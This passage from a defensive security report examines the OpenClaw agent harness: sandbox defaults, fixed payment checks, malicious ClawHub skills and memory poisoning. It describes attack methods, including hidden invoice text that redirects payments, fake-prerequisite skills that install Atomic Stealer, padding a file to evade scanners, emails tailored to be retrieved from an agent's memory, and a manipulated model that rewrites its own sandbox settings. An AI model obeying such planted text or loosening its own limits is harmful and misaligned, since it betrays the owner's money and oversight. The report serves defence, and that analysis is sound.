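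If the agent tries to contact anything its policy doesn't already allow, the OpenShell program holds the request and shows it to the operator. An approval lasts for that session, and making it permanent requires editing the policy file and running setup again. The owner picks one of three access levels during setup. The default is the middle level, Balanced, which adds access to several software sources and the Brave search service.

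This is a much better starting point for the shop, but the list is less strict than it looks. Almost anyone can publish on GitHub and npm, so permitting either site in full also permits pages from a great many strangers. The list also includes ClawHub, where some skills have been malicious. A list made for the invoice job would leave out all three sites once the skill was installed.

Coding agents from the large AI companies also had stricter default settings than OpenClaw. In late 2025, OpenAI's Codex normally confined commands to the project folder, gave them no network access, and asked the user before exceeding those limits. Anthropic's Claude Code asked before it edited files or ran most commands, though its sandbox was off unless the user turned it on. Strict defaults restrict these agents less than they would a personal assistant, because coding is a narrower job and much of it can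 be done in one folder, without access to mail, calendars or payments.

A strict default can also stop applying when one agent runs inside another. OpenClaw can use Claude Code to do its work, and it starts Claude Code in its normal permission mode. But OpenClaw then answers Claude Code's permission requests according to its own command policy, even if that policy allows everything, so an owner who chose Claude Code for its strict default may not get it.

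### Limits the agent cannot change

An agent with broad access to the computer may be able to edit these settings where they are stored. OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* reports that, before version 2026.4.20, a manipulated model with access to the owner's configuration tool could make lasting changes to its own sandbox and login settings.

*ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares three places to put a safeguard: written rules in the agent's context, a plug-in inside the harness, and a separate "watcher" program outside it. It rates written rules weakest because they depend on the model understanding and obeying them, and because an attacker can instruct the agent to remove them. A plug-in is firmer because it is ordinary code, but it catches only the patterns its programmers foresaw. The paper rates the watcher highest because it runs outside the agent's own environment, which makes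 it harder for a compromised agent to switch off.

The general argument is convincing, but the watcher only partly follows it. It learns what the agent is doing through skills and plug-ins installed in OpenClaw, so an agent that tampered with those might stop it from seeing what happens. The watcher is also an agent, so it can judge whether an action looks suspicious, but its model could be fooled, which makes it less suitable as the last barrier. That should be something simpler, such as an operating-system account that has no permission to open the owner's personal files.

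OpenClaw has some barriers of this kind. Its Gateway can send work to a second computer, whose owner can require every session to run in a container. That requirement is in the second computer's settings, and the Gateway's request cannot specify an exception, so an agent that took over the Gateway would still run in a container on the second computer.

An agent should also be allowed to tighten a limit but never to loosen it. In OpenClaw, a single command can request more approval than the standing policy requires, but not less. The restrictions that people place on a single turn work the same way within a session. This rule barely reduces the agent's usefulness, and nobody has to judge whether its reason for requesting more access is good.

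### How a fixed check on a tool call works

The simplest external limit on an agent is a short program that checks each tool call before it runs and always returns the same result for the same request in the same circumstances.

Suppose the shop's agent can pay only through a tool that takes a supplier's name, an invoice number and an amount. Before any money moves, the checking program does the following:

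1. It looks up the supplier in a list that only the owner can edit, and refuses if the name is missing.
2. It takes the bank account number from that list, and ignores any number in the invoice.
3. It refuses if the shop has already paid that invoice number.
4. It holds the payment for the owner if the amount is over $2,000 or would take the week's total over $6,000.
5. Otherwise it releases the payment.

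The hidden line about a new bank account now has no effect, because even if the model accepts it as true, the tool has no field for an account number. If the agent splits a large invoice to get around the $2,000 limit, the second part fails because the invoice number has already been used. The program doesn't read the invoices, so nothing written in them can change the rules it enforces.

Such a check is only as reliable as the information it receives. OpenClaw's own checks mostly concern commands, which are much vaguer requests than payments. An owner can permit one program with one exact set of arguments, such as Python running a particular script. OpenClaw then tries to verify that the script is the one she approved, and refuses to run it if the file has changed. If several commands are chained together, each must be on the list of permitted commands.

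But the list shows only that a script will run, not whom it will pay. OpenClaw's developers acknowledge that their checks do not capture everything that a language such as Python might load and run. If the owner permits Python in general, she permits almost anything that could be written in it. OpenClaw has an extra check for code typed directly into a command, but it is off by default.

For this reason, an agent with five narrow tools is much easier to police than one with a command line. OpenClaw's hardened configuration, a set of stricter settings for owners to copy, removes the command line and the file tools, leaving an agent that can do little besides send messages. It doesn't include the payment checks above. The shop owner probably can't write those, so someone else would have to, for example as a plug-in.

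### Separating instructions from data

Fixed checks apply to the model's requests. A complementary approach is to control the model's inputs and how they affect the plan.

OpenClaw puts markers around outside text and labels it as external and untrusted. It also removes certain character sequences that separate speakers' turns in some locally run models. Otherwise, an email could contain a forged boundary, and the model might treat the text after it as a message from the owner. Removing the sequences prevents this particular attack, but the model may still follow instructions in text labeled untrusted.

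OpenClaw's developers recommend a separate reader agent, which gives a stronger separation. It is safer still if the reader fills in a form instead of writing a summary. An invoice form would have fixed fields for the supplier, invoice number, amount and due date. A program can reject a form whose amount is not a number or whose supplier is not on the list.

If the agent decides on its steps before it reads any outside text, the text can affect the values in those steps but can't add new ones. For example, the agent can plan from the owner's message alone to find the week's invoices, extract four fields from each, and submit each for payment. A request for the customer list in one of the emails couldn't then add a step to send it.

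A fixed plan makes an agent less useful, since much useful work requires it to change what it does based on what it reads. If a supplier writes that an invoice was sent by mistake and a corrected one will follow on Monday, a good assistant would wait, but an agent with a fixed plan would pay the wrong invoice.

### What prompt-injection tests can tell an owner

In the public prompt-injection competition, attacks succeeded between 0.5% and 8.5% of the time, depending on the model. If the shop received one hostile invoice a month, and each had an independent chance of succeeding at these rates, the chance of at least one success in a year would be about 6% with the most resistant model and about 66% with the least. Choosing a more resistant model is therefore worthwhile, but it is not enough protection for an account that holds the shop's money.

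Those rates come from older models and depend heavily on who is attacking. Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks shows only whether it stops those attacks, but a real thief can adapt. In adaptive testing, the attackers know how the defence works, watch what fails and change their approach. Human attackers working this way got past published defences more than 80% of the time.

So an owner should not remove the outside limits just because a particular filter or model has a low attack success rate. Filters are still useful even when adaptive attacks often beat them, because many attackers reuse attacks they find. A filter that stops those copied attacks leaves fewer for the remaining barriers to handle.

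OpenClaw's developers warn that smaller and cheaper models are easier to hijack, and advise owners not to use them for agents that have tools or read untrusted mail. An owner who switches to a cheaper model to save money can make the agent less secure without realizing it.

### How much usefulness to give up

Every restriction described so far removes something that someone wants. IMDA calls the trade-off between safety and helpfulness inherent, because a personal assistant needs some freedom and access to be useful. It therefore wants people to accept the risk deliberately.

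Users choose to install OpenClaw, and its public documentation is unusually frank. That is a fair defence of its permissive settings when the users are programmers, as the first ones were. It is weaker when the user is a shop owner who followed a short guide, since she can't knowingly accept a risk that nobody mentioned during setup. The settings would be easier to defend if the setup program asked, in plain words, whether the agent will read messages or files from strangers, and turned on the sandbox for anyone who answered yes.

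The January documentation recommends starting with the smallest access that works and widening it with experience, which is a better principle than the present defaults follow. Strict defaults cause visible failures, such as a script that can't reach the payment service, and the owner can fix these one at a time. With loose defaults, there is no sign of trouble until something has gone wrong. But strict defaults may annoy an owner into turning off all the restrictions at once. The middle course is to make each permission easy to grant separately, as NemoClaw does for network addresses.

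### The invoice agent under loose and strict settings

The shop's agent could run under either of these arrangements. The loose column includes OpenClaw's current defaults for files, commands, addresses and approvals, and two mistakes by the owner involving messages and the network.

| Setting | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Anyone in the staff group chat can give orders | Only the owner can |
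| Network | The Gateway listens on the shop's Wi-Fi | The Gateway listens only to its own computer |
| Files | Everything the owner's account can open | One folder of invoices |
| Commands | Run directly on the computer | Run in a sandbox |
| Outside addresses | Any | The mail, model and payment services |
| Approval | None | The owner approves large payments and new suppliers |

Under the loose settings, a hidden line in one invoice can redirect a payment unless the model ignores it. A malicious skill can read the payment key and send it to a stranger. The part-time assistant can order a refund for his cousin. If an invoice exceeds the payment service's daily limit, the agent can search the whole disk for another way to pay.

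With the strict settings and the five-step payment check, the hidden line cannot change the account number. The skill can still do harm inside the sandbox, but it cannot send anything to a stranger's server. The agent ignores the assistant's request and has no access to the owner's personal files.

The skill could still misread $190 as $1,900 and overpay a genuine supplier without any of the checks detecting the error. But without the owner's approval, no more than $6,000 can leave the account in a week, and all of it would go to businesses she knows and can telephone. She can understand that risk and decide whether to take it. However, IMDA advises individuals not to use the open-source version of OpenClaw for financial transactions at all. She could follow that advice and keep much of the benefit by having the agent prepare payments for her to release.

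The strict arrangement takes more work. She has to list her suppliers, open three addresses in the sandbox, and deal with a delay whenever a new supplier sends a bill. She would probably need help with the sandbox and would certainly need someone to write the code that checks payments.

### Grades for each setting

These grades describe availability as of December 2026, mainly on the evidence of OpenClaw's documentation.

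| Safeguard | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of unknown senders | In general use | On by default for most chat services |
| Gateway closed to other computers | In general use | On by default, except in containers |
| Login required for the Gateway | In general use | The Gateway refuses connections without it |
| Labels on outside text | In general use | OpenClaw adds them unless the owner disables them |
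| Limits on files | Available but optional | The agent otherwise has its owner's access |
| Sandbox for commands | Available but optional | Off by default in OpenClaw, on in NemoClaw |
| Egress control | Available but optional | Comes with OpenClaw's sandbox or with NemoClaw |
| Approval or fixed rules for commands | Available but optional | Off by default since April 2026 |
| Separate reader for untrusted text | Available but optional | The owner has to set up a second agent |
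| Independent watcher | Specified or prototyped | Liu and colleagues have released working code |

The container exception matters because people often choose a container for safety. Running all of OpenClaw in one gives an owner's files some protection, but it also makes the Gateway listen more widely than it would on her ordinary computer. She should check the network setting before connecting the agent to anything.

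## How can skills be checked before an agent uses them?

Strict settings limit what a malicious skill can do in the shop, but it is safer for the owner not to install one. ClawHub listed more than 67,000 skills in May 2026, too many for anyone to read, so most of the checking has to be automatic. It also has to work on software that consists largely of ordinary prose.

### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

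A skill is a folder with a file called SKILL.md, which contains metadata, including the skill's name and description, followed by instructions in plain language. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates, but most skills have no scripts. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found scripts in 44% of ClawHub's skills in March 2026 and in 12% to 16% of skills from three other sources.

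*Agent Skills in the Wild* describes how agents load a skill in stages. At first the model receives only the metadata of each installed skill, which takes up little of its context. When the shop owner asks for the week's invoices to be paid, the model matches her request to the invoice skill's description, and the harness adds the full instructions. The agent runs the skill's scripts only when it needs them. This lets an owner install many skills without filling the context, but it also gives a skill's author a lot of influence over when the agent uses it, because the author writes the description.

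According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026), installing a skill grants no new access, but it gives the skill authority to direct how the agent uses its existing access.

### Why an antivirus scan can miss a harmful skill

Antivirus engines mostly look for known malware and for code that resembles it. A skill can do harm without containing either.

VirusTotal runs files through about seventy antivirus engines. Its *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a ClawHub skill called "Yahoo Finance" that none of them flagged. The package had almost no code, but its instructions told users to install another program first. Windows users got a link to a password-protected ZIP file on GitHub, along with the password. Mac users got a link to a script that fetched Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. Sixteen engines recognised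 the Mac program when VirusTotal submitted it separately, but they could not detect it when they scanned the skill because the program was on someone else's server.

Some harmful skills use no malware at any stage. Suppose the invoice skill tells the agent to send a copy of every invoice to a certain address for backup. This is a useful feature if the address belongs to the shop, but theft if it belongs to a stranger. The wording is the same either way, so a scanner has to work out what the skill is for and whether the instruction fits that purpose. Language models can attempt this, and most newer scanners use one, but planted text can fool the scanner's model too.

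### ClawHavoc and the first scanning pipeline

The fake-prerequisite trick was common on ClawHub by the start of February 2026. Koi (2026), a security company, audited all 2,857 skills then on the registry and found 341 malicious ones. According to The Hacker News (2026), 335 of these used fake prerequisites to install Atomic Stealer. Koi named that campaign ClawHavoc. By 16 February, the registry had grown to over 10,700 skills, and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones. Some of the new malicious skills posed as security scanners.

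Koi put the malicious share at 12% at first and about 8% two weeks later. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) repeats a Cisco estimate of roughly 20%, which does not fit Koi's totals. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* traces the 1,184 skills to 12 accounts, one of which published 677. VirusTotal separately found 314 malicious skills from a single publisher. The totals are uncertain, but it is fairly clear that a handful of accounts published most of the malicious skills. VPN Central reports that any GitHub account more than a week old could publish at the time.

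OpenClaw responded that month with a partnership with VirusTotal. The process for each new skill was as follows:

1. ClawHub packed the skill's files into a ZIP file, with a record of the publisher and version history.
2. It computed a hash of the package, a short fingerprint that changes if any file changes.
3. It looked up the hash in VirusTotal's database and used the existing analysis if there was one.
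4. Otherwise, it uploaded the package for a new scan.
5. Code Insight, a VirusTotal tool that uses Google's Gemini model, read the instructions and scripts and summarised what they would do.
6. ClawHub approved skills with a "benign" verdict, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones.
7. It scanned every active skill again each day.

The fifth step was the important addition, because it could catch a skill like "Yahoo Finance" from its instructions alone. The daily scans helped with skills that turned malicious after approval. But the scan ran after publication, so users could find a new skill before it had a verdict.

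OpenClaw's maintainers called the partnership "not a silver bullet" and warned that a clean scan does not mean a skill is safe. They said a skill could use natural language to direct an agent to do harm without triggering a virus signature, and that a carefully written prompt injection would not appear in a threat database.

### What got past the scanners

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May and reported in June that it had found five harmful skills still available. Two, published on 17 May, were assistants for users of the trading site TradingView. They used almost the same method as ClawHavoc, a fake prerequisite and a link to a page of commands, but with a new server and a different data-stealing program. ClawHub's audit passed one of them and gave no verdict on the other.

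A skill called omnicogg evaded the scanners because its author put the malicious command at the start of a README file and followed it with 22 megabytes of padding. Many scanners skip unusually large files, and VirusTotal returned a clean verdict. The security company JFrog had described the skill publicly in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

The other two skills did not use malware. One, money-radar, gave financial advice. Before each answer, it fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website, and the agent then recommended those products with links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time without changing the skill. The other, letssendit, had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet so the operator could buy a new token cheaply before the public did.

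OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts. The five cases show several separate ways the scanners failed, but they cannot show how often, and Unit 42's parent company sells competing protection. Better rules could have caught the TradingView skills, and refusing to publish anything too large to scan would have stopped omnicogg. But no inspection of money-radar's package could have established what the agent would recommend the following week.

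### ClawHub's present checks

In June, OpenClaw announced that it would check skills before publication. Three scanners would examine each skill: VirusTotal, OpenClaw's own search for dangerous code patterns, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which assesses the skill's instructions and the powers it asks for. In a step called ClawScan, an OpenAI Codex agent would then review the results, along with the skill's provenance and moderation history, and give a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious.

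*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared the three scanners on 67,453 skills. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they were studying their own system, but the results do not make any single scanner look reliable. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills. Of those, 82% were flagged by only one of the three, and 468 skills were flagged by all three.

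The scanners disagreed mainly because they look for different things. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that ClawHub finally judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 7%. Among the skills that ClawHub judged suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75% and VirusTotal 13%. For about a quarter of the malicious verdicts, no scanner had raised an alarm, and ClawScan relied on its other information. None of the three fully observes what a skill does when an agent runs it.

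The process had changed again by late November. OpenClaw's *Publishing* explains that ClawHub stores each new release as pending and keeps it out of search and installation until the checks pass. ClawHub doesn't publish the release if the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or time out. This closes the gap in the February process and is a sensible way to treat files that scanners cannot handle.

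The current version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists SkillSpector, ClawScan's risk analysis, and A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent. OpenClaw still listed VirusTotal in June but has since removed it, apparently without announcing the change. If ClawHub has stopped using VirusTotal, it has lost a scanner that flagged many of the malicious skills. A.I.G cannot inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejects any skill that contains them until Tencent fixes this.

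Users see one of four results (pass, review, warn or malicious) and a separate risk level for how much power the skill has. A skill that posts to the owner's social media accounts could do only what it claims and still get "review" with medium risk. OpenClaw cautions that the audits don't guarantee safety.

### What publishers have to show

ClawHub has few requirements for publishing a skill. The publisher signs in, and ClawHub checks that the account may publish under the chosen name and that the files and metadata are valid. Publishers cannot label their own skills "official", "verified" or "trusted".

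The minimum age for an account is unclear. A community guide from ClawKit lists an error message for GitHub accounts less than 14 days old, but ClawHub's publishing instructions do not mention a minimum age. A one- or two-week minimum would not delay a patient attacker much.

Plugins, which extend OpenClaw itself, face stricter rules. A plugin's name must match the account that publishes it, and the publisher must identify the source code and the exact revision. Publishers can also link a plugin to a particular GitHub project and release process, so they no longer need to store a long-lived password there that could be stolen.

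It would make sense to extend some of this to skills, and to limit how many a new account can publish. A limit of five in the first month, for example, would have seriously hindered an account with 677 malicious skills and would hardly affect most honest authors. The attacker could open more accounts, but that takes work and leaves more traces. ClawHub now checks publishers daily for signs of abuse, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*. It can warn an account automatically and then act against it if the signs persist.

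### How common are dangerous skills?

Published estimates of the share of skills that raise security concerns range from less than 1% to almost half. The estimates differ mostly because researchers counted different things. A vulnerable skill has a weakness or uses a risky practice that could lead to harm, whatever its author intended. A suspicious skill has features that someone should investigate before installing it. A malicious skill is one its author made to do harm.

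| Study | Sample | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 skills, December 2025 | At least one risky pattern | 26.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills, January 2026 | Malicious behaviour confirmed in test runs and by reviewers | 0.16% |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 skills, May 2026 | ClawHub verdict of "suspicious" | 37.8% |
| Koc and colleagues | The same skills | ClawHub verdict of "malicious" | 0.3% |
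| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 skills, July and August 2026 | Verdict of suspicious or malicious intent | 5.4% |

The 26.1% figure refers to vulnerable skills. *Agent Skills in the Wild* combined code analysis with language-model classifiers to look for 14 patterns, from hidden instructions to software dependencies without a fixed version. The researchers say that their method cannot reliably separate malice from carelessness, but 5.2% of skills had at least one pattern they rated severe enough to suggest malicious intent. On a hand-labelled sample, 86.7% of the skills the method flagged were vulnerable by the study's definition, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable ones.

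In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied a much stricter standard for calling a skill malicious. They collected 98,380 skills from two indexes, skills.rest and skillsmp, and used pattern matching and a language model to flag 4,287. They ran each flagged skill several times in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and keys, and recorded its network traffic and system calls. In 762 cases something suspicious happened, such as a fake key leaving the container. Two researchers examined those cases and confirmed 157 skills as malicious. A single actor was behind 54% of the malicious skills, and the registries removed all 157.

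There is little doubt that the 157 skills are malicious, but the true number may be higher. The team did not run the 94,093 skills that passed the initial screening, so it would have missed a well-disguised malicious skill among them.

Holzbauer and colleagues studied false alarms. They collected 238,180 skills and noted that ClawHub's scanners had flagged 46.8% of its skills, compared with 6% at another marketplace. The paper calls the flagged ClawHub skills "malicious" in one place and "suspicious" in another, but only "suspicious" fits the later ClawHub data. The researchers checked 2,887 flagged cases that had a GitHub project behind them, comparing the skill's behaviour with the project's code and documentation and considering how established the project was. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

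The 0.52% is a share of flagged cases, not of all skills. The figure also depends on context that an attacker can partly fake by writing a plausible project to go with the skill. Holzbauer and colleagues found that outsiders could take over seven abandoned GitHub repositories that marketplaces still listed as the source of 121 skills.

Pandey and colleagues' 5.4% is higher than ClawHub's 0.3%, but it includes suspicious skills as well as malicious ones. About a third of the skills with any sign of threat were hacking tools, which a security tester might want. The researchers used their own company's scanner, and when they scanned 89 skills again, only 84% got the same verdict. To check for missed threats, they read 140 randomly chosen skills that the scanner had labelled benign in full, and found no threats.

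Their more useful finding is that honest skills can also expose users to attack. Half of all listings could apparently run shell commands, and 13% could access credentials. Of the 1,621 listings that exposed users most, four in five showed no sign of malicious intent. A check for malice would pass them, but an attacker who tricked the agent could use the same capabilities against the agent's owner.

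All of these figures cover only what was on the registries at the time. By May, ClawHub had removed or marked the skills from the early campaigns, so its 0.3% is a poor guide to what someone browsing in early February would have found.

Popularity doesn't help much to tell good skills from bad. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,500 ClawHub skills and failed over 90% of the most popular ones. A failure rate that high may reflect the audit's strictness as much as problems with the skills. But Pandey and colleagues also found that more popular skills tended to expose users to more risk, probably because they do more.

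### Why most alarms are false

When malicious skills are rare, even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *d* is the share of malicious skills that the scanner flags, and *f* is the share of harmless skills that it flags.

ClawHub had 67,453 skills in May, of which it judged 206 malicious. If those were the only malicious ones, a hypothetical scanner that detects 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would raise about 185 real alarms and 3,362 false ones.

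| Registry | Malicious skills | Assumed false-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub, May 2026 | 206 of 67,453 | 5% | 185 | 3,362 | 95% |
| ClawHub, May 2026 | 206 of 67,453 | 1% | 185 | 672 | 78% |
| ClawHub, Koi's first audit | 341 of 2,857 | 5% | 307 | 126 | 29% |

The same scanner would have looked far more accurate during ClawHavoc because more of the skills were malicious. Accuracy figures from test sets with a large share of malicious skills can be misleading for the same reason. Real attacks may also be harder to detect than artificial ones. Ou and colleagues' detector had F1 scores of 0.905 and 0.966 on two benchmarks, but 0.807 on one built from malicious skills found in the wild. F1 combines the share of malicious skills detected with the share of alarms that are real, and a perfect score is 1.

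ClawHub's results fit the calculation. VirusTotal flagged 5,225 skills in May, and ClawHub judged 150 of those, or about 3%, to be malicious. These figures are somewhat circular because ClawHub used VirusTotal's findings to reach its verdicts.

A skill that passes is still less likely to be malicious. Under the assumptions in the first row, a skill picked at random has a 1 in 327 chance of being malicious, compared with about 1 in 3,100 for one picked at random from those that passed. The second figure is too optimistic if attackers revise their skills until they pass. ClawHub lets publishers download the scan results for a blocked version so that they can fix it, which is fair to honest authors but also gives attackers useful feedback until ClawHub bans their accounts.

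### Signatures and fixed versions

A digital signature lets a user check that a skill is the one its publisher released. The publisher computes a hash of the files and signs it with a secret key. The user's software computes the hash again and checks it against the signature with a matching public key. If anyone has changed a single character, the check fails. NVIDIA uses this method to sign the skills it publishes, and the signature covers every file in the skill's folder.

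Signing would stop someone who broke into a download server from swapping in a different skill. It would not stop a publisher from signing a malicious skill, and even a known publisher can make mistakes. Koc and colleagues describe a skill for controlling Roku televisions, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, that accepted commands over Telegram without clear access control or proper disclosure. As of mid-2026, ClawHub had plans for signing but had not introduced it.

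Skills often depend on other software packages. Pinning a package's version means specifying exactly which release to use, so that a later and possibly malicious release cannot replace it unnoticed. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, 99% of the 2,871 listings with dependencies had at least one that was not pinned. The shop's invoice skill could therefore pass every check on Monday and install a compromised package on Friday, even though its own files had not changed.

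Neither measure would have stopped money-radar, because its files stayed the same while the list on its publisher's website could change. To stop it, the registry would have to reject skills that fetch instructions or recommendations from outside, or the owner would have to block the site.

### Permissions the harness could enforce

The sample skill in *Agent Skills in the Wild* includes a list headed "permissions", which people could easily mistake for the kind of permissions that phones enforce. Phone apps have to request access to the camera or contacts, and the phone refuses anything the user has not granted.

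The standard skill format has only an optional list of tools that the skill's author wants the agent to use without asking. According to Pandey and colleagues, at least one major agent skips its confirmation prompts for the tools on this list but leaves all other tools available, so the list doesn't restrict what the agent can use. The list also can't refer to passwords or other credentials.

Few skill authors list the tools their skill uses, and most who do get the list wrong. Of 6,061 listings with readable metadata, 770 declared any tools. Of those 770, 59% left out something the skill could do, and only 22% gave an accurate list. On ClawHub, 88% of the declarations were incomplete. An incomplete list misleads a reviewer but leaves the usual prompts in place for the missing tools. An excessive list is worse for security because it switches off prompts for tools the skill does not need,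 and 39% of the declarations were excessive.

In an enforced version, the invoice skill would declare that it reads one folder and needs no network access, and the harness would run its scripts in a sandbox with exactly those limits. The registry would then have the much easier task of deciding whether an invoice reader should need those permissions. SkillGuard, a permission framework that Pandey and colleagues cite, proposes a vocabulary for such declarations.

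Skill developers might request more permissions than they need, as developers of phone apps and browser extensions tend to do, and users might approve the excess out of habit. Permissions on scripts also can't fully control a skill, because its instructions act through the agent. If the agent may make payments, a skill with no permissions of its own could still contain instructions to make one.

### Test runs and human review

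Running a skill in isolation can reveal behaviour that isn't apparent from its files, as it did in Liu and colleagues' study. Koc and colleagues consider this the most accurate check, though it takes a lot of resources to run on a large registry.

A test run shows only what a skill did during that run. Half the listings in Pandey and colleagues' sample could run shell commands, but only about one in twelve did so in the test. They also found setup scripts that would make lasting changes to an agent's configuration, but the test never ran them because the skill's files contained no instruction to run them. A malicious author could also write a skill that waits a week before acting, or acts only when it finds a real payment account. File analysis and test runs found very different threats: the analysis flagged 303 listings, the test runs flagged 44, and both flagged only 11.

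Guo and colleagues' other main concern is that skills that are harmless separately can be risky together. One skill might collect the shop's invoices into a spreadsheet, and another might publish spreadsheets on the web. ClawHub's skills in May could form about 2.3 billion pairs, so nobody can test every combination in advance. The owner's harness is a better place to catch risky combinations because it has to consider only the skills she has installed.

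A human reviewer can consider purpose and context, and can recognise a novel fraud like letssendit, but the number of skills makes human review difficult. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 25,504 skills that ClawHub called suspicious in May would take one person about 4,250 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. Ten minutes is a guess, and probably too low for a skill with long scripts.

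Pandey and colleagues suggest prioritizing dangerous combinations of powers. In their sample, 397 listings could both read credentials and send data out, few enough for people to read. ClawHub's staff review some cases, including user reports, but the publishing process relies on automated checks.

### Recalling an installed skill

A malicious skill will eventually pass every check and be discovered only after people have installed it. ClawHub can then hide the skill, block further downloads and ban its publisher. Staff can also permanently remove a single bad version and direct new users to a safe one, according to a copy of ClawHub's moderation instructions on Tessl.

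None of this affects the copy on the shop's computer. Installing a skill copies its folder, and ClawHub's documentation describes no way to disable copies that people already have. OpenClaw promises to announce publicly when a registry failure has let malicious content reach users, but the owner would have to see the announcement and realise that it concerned her.

A proper recall would need the registry to publish a signed list of withdrawn versions, and each harness to check that list regularly and before loading any skill. A harness that found a match would stop using the skill, notify the owner, and list what the skill could have accessed, so that she knew which passwords and keys to replace.

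Recalling a malicious skill might not undo the damage. Some of the early ClawHub malware created scheduled tasks that kept running after the user had deleted the skill, and a skill can also leave instructions in the agent's memory. The power to disable software on thousands of computers is also dangerous if misused, so it would be safer if a recall could only stop a skill, and never install or run anything.

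### Grades for checks on skills

These grades mainly concern ClawHub, on the evidence of its documentation in late November 2026 unless the table gives another date.

| Safeguard | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scan before publication | In general use | ClawHub holds every release until its checks pass |
| Proof of who the publisher is | Available but optional | Organisations can claim their names with evidence, but anyone else needs only an account |
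| Signing | Available but optional | NVIDIA signs its own skills; ClawHub had only proposed signing by June |
| Fixed versions of dependencies | Available but optional | Authors can specify them, but very few do so throughout |
| Enforced permissions for each skill | Specified or prototyped | SkillGuard proposes a framework; the standard format does not restrict anything |
| Test run before publication | Specified or prototyped | Researchers have done this for thousands of skills, but ClawHub does not list it among its checks |
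| Human review of every skill | Missing | Staff review only some cases |
| Removal from the registry | In general use | ClawHub can hide skills, revoke versions and ban publishers |
| Recall of installed copies | Missing | ClawHub's moderation rules cover the registry only |

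## How should an agent's memory be managed?

A malicious skill or hostile email can leave content in an agent's memory that affects the agent's work weeks after the owner has deleted the skill or email.

Turning memory off would prevent this, but the shop's owner would then have to tell the agent every Friday which suppliers give a discount for early payment. The practical problem is deciding which notes an agent should keep and which of them it should act on.

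### Four kinds of text that shape a session

Saved text stays in files or databases until the harness copies it into the current context, and the timing depends on the kind of text.

| Kind of text | Example from the shop | When the model sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Present context | This Friday's messages, invoices and tool results | Until the session ends or the harness shortens it |
| Retrieved records | A conversation from March about a late delivery | Only when a search selects it |
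| Stored notes | A supplier's discount terms, in a file called MEMORY.md | From the start of each session |
| Standing instructions | "Never pay a new supplier without asking me", in AGENTS.md | From the start of each session |

OpenClaw gives stored notes and standing instructions the same authority. It reloads both when a session starts, and nothing shows the model which lines came from the owner and which from a stranger's email. To test the consequences, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ZoneClaw*, put into an agent's memory a habit of adding a short "Risk and Assumption Review" to its documents. The agent added the review in 14 of 30 tasks, though no user had asked for it. It never added the review when the user's request overruled the habit, and added it four times when another note discouraged unrequested additions. An owner can therefore cancel a bad note only if she foresees it.

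### How one note is written, found and used

Suppose a thief emails the shop's agent, claiming that a supplier's accounts office has a new address and that statements should go there from now on. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested attacks like this on agents that handle mail and calendars.

The agent first has to save the claim to memory. In some products, the model decides what to save and calls a memory tool. In others, a separate program reads each conversation afterwards and picks out facts. Some systems keep whole messages, while others keep a summary that occasionally omits the attacker's wording by chance.

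Later, the owner asks the agent to send the supplier a statement, and the harness looks for relevant memories. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of doing this. ChatGPT places every saved memory in the context. Some systems have a second model choose which memories to include. Others use a similarity search, which turns the request and each memory into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then retrieves the few memories closest to the request.

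An attacker can tailor a hostile message to a similarity search without seeing the agent. Torres and colleagues' method sorts a public collection of business emails into topics and picks the topic that fits the expected request. It then rewords the message until the message's average similarity to that topic passes a threshold.

Once the note is in the context, the agent sends the statement to the thief. The owner's request was ordinary, so it wouldn't have looked suspicious.

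### How often planted memories work

Memory poisoning means planting text that an agent saves and that affects a later task, as Deng and colleagues did with their false rule in OpenClaw. Several groups have since measured how often such attacks succeed.

Ma and colleagues attacked OpenClaw through emails, chat posts, a forum and a marketplace. In one scenario, the agent learned to send a hidden copy of outgoing mail to the attacker. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) studied a hospital-records agent whose users all share one memory. Their attacker was an ordinary user trying to make the agent return the wrong patient's data.

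| Study | Agent tested | Attacker's access | Memory at the start | Success without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torres and colleagues | Five memory systems, each with four models | Sends emails and calendar invitations | A simulated working week | About 98% saved, and about 60% changed later behaviour |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Six models, with later agent tasks run in OpenClaw | Controls a document that the user shares | Planted memories mixed with ordinary ones | 3% to 66% from start to finish, on related agent tasks |
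| Ma and colleagues | OpenClaw with four models | Sends or posts content that the agent reads | A clean workspace | 372 of 480 trials (78%) |
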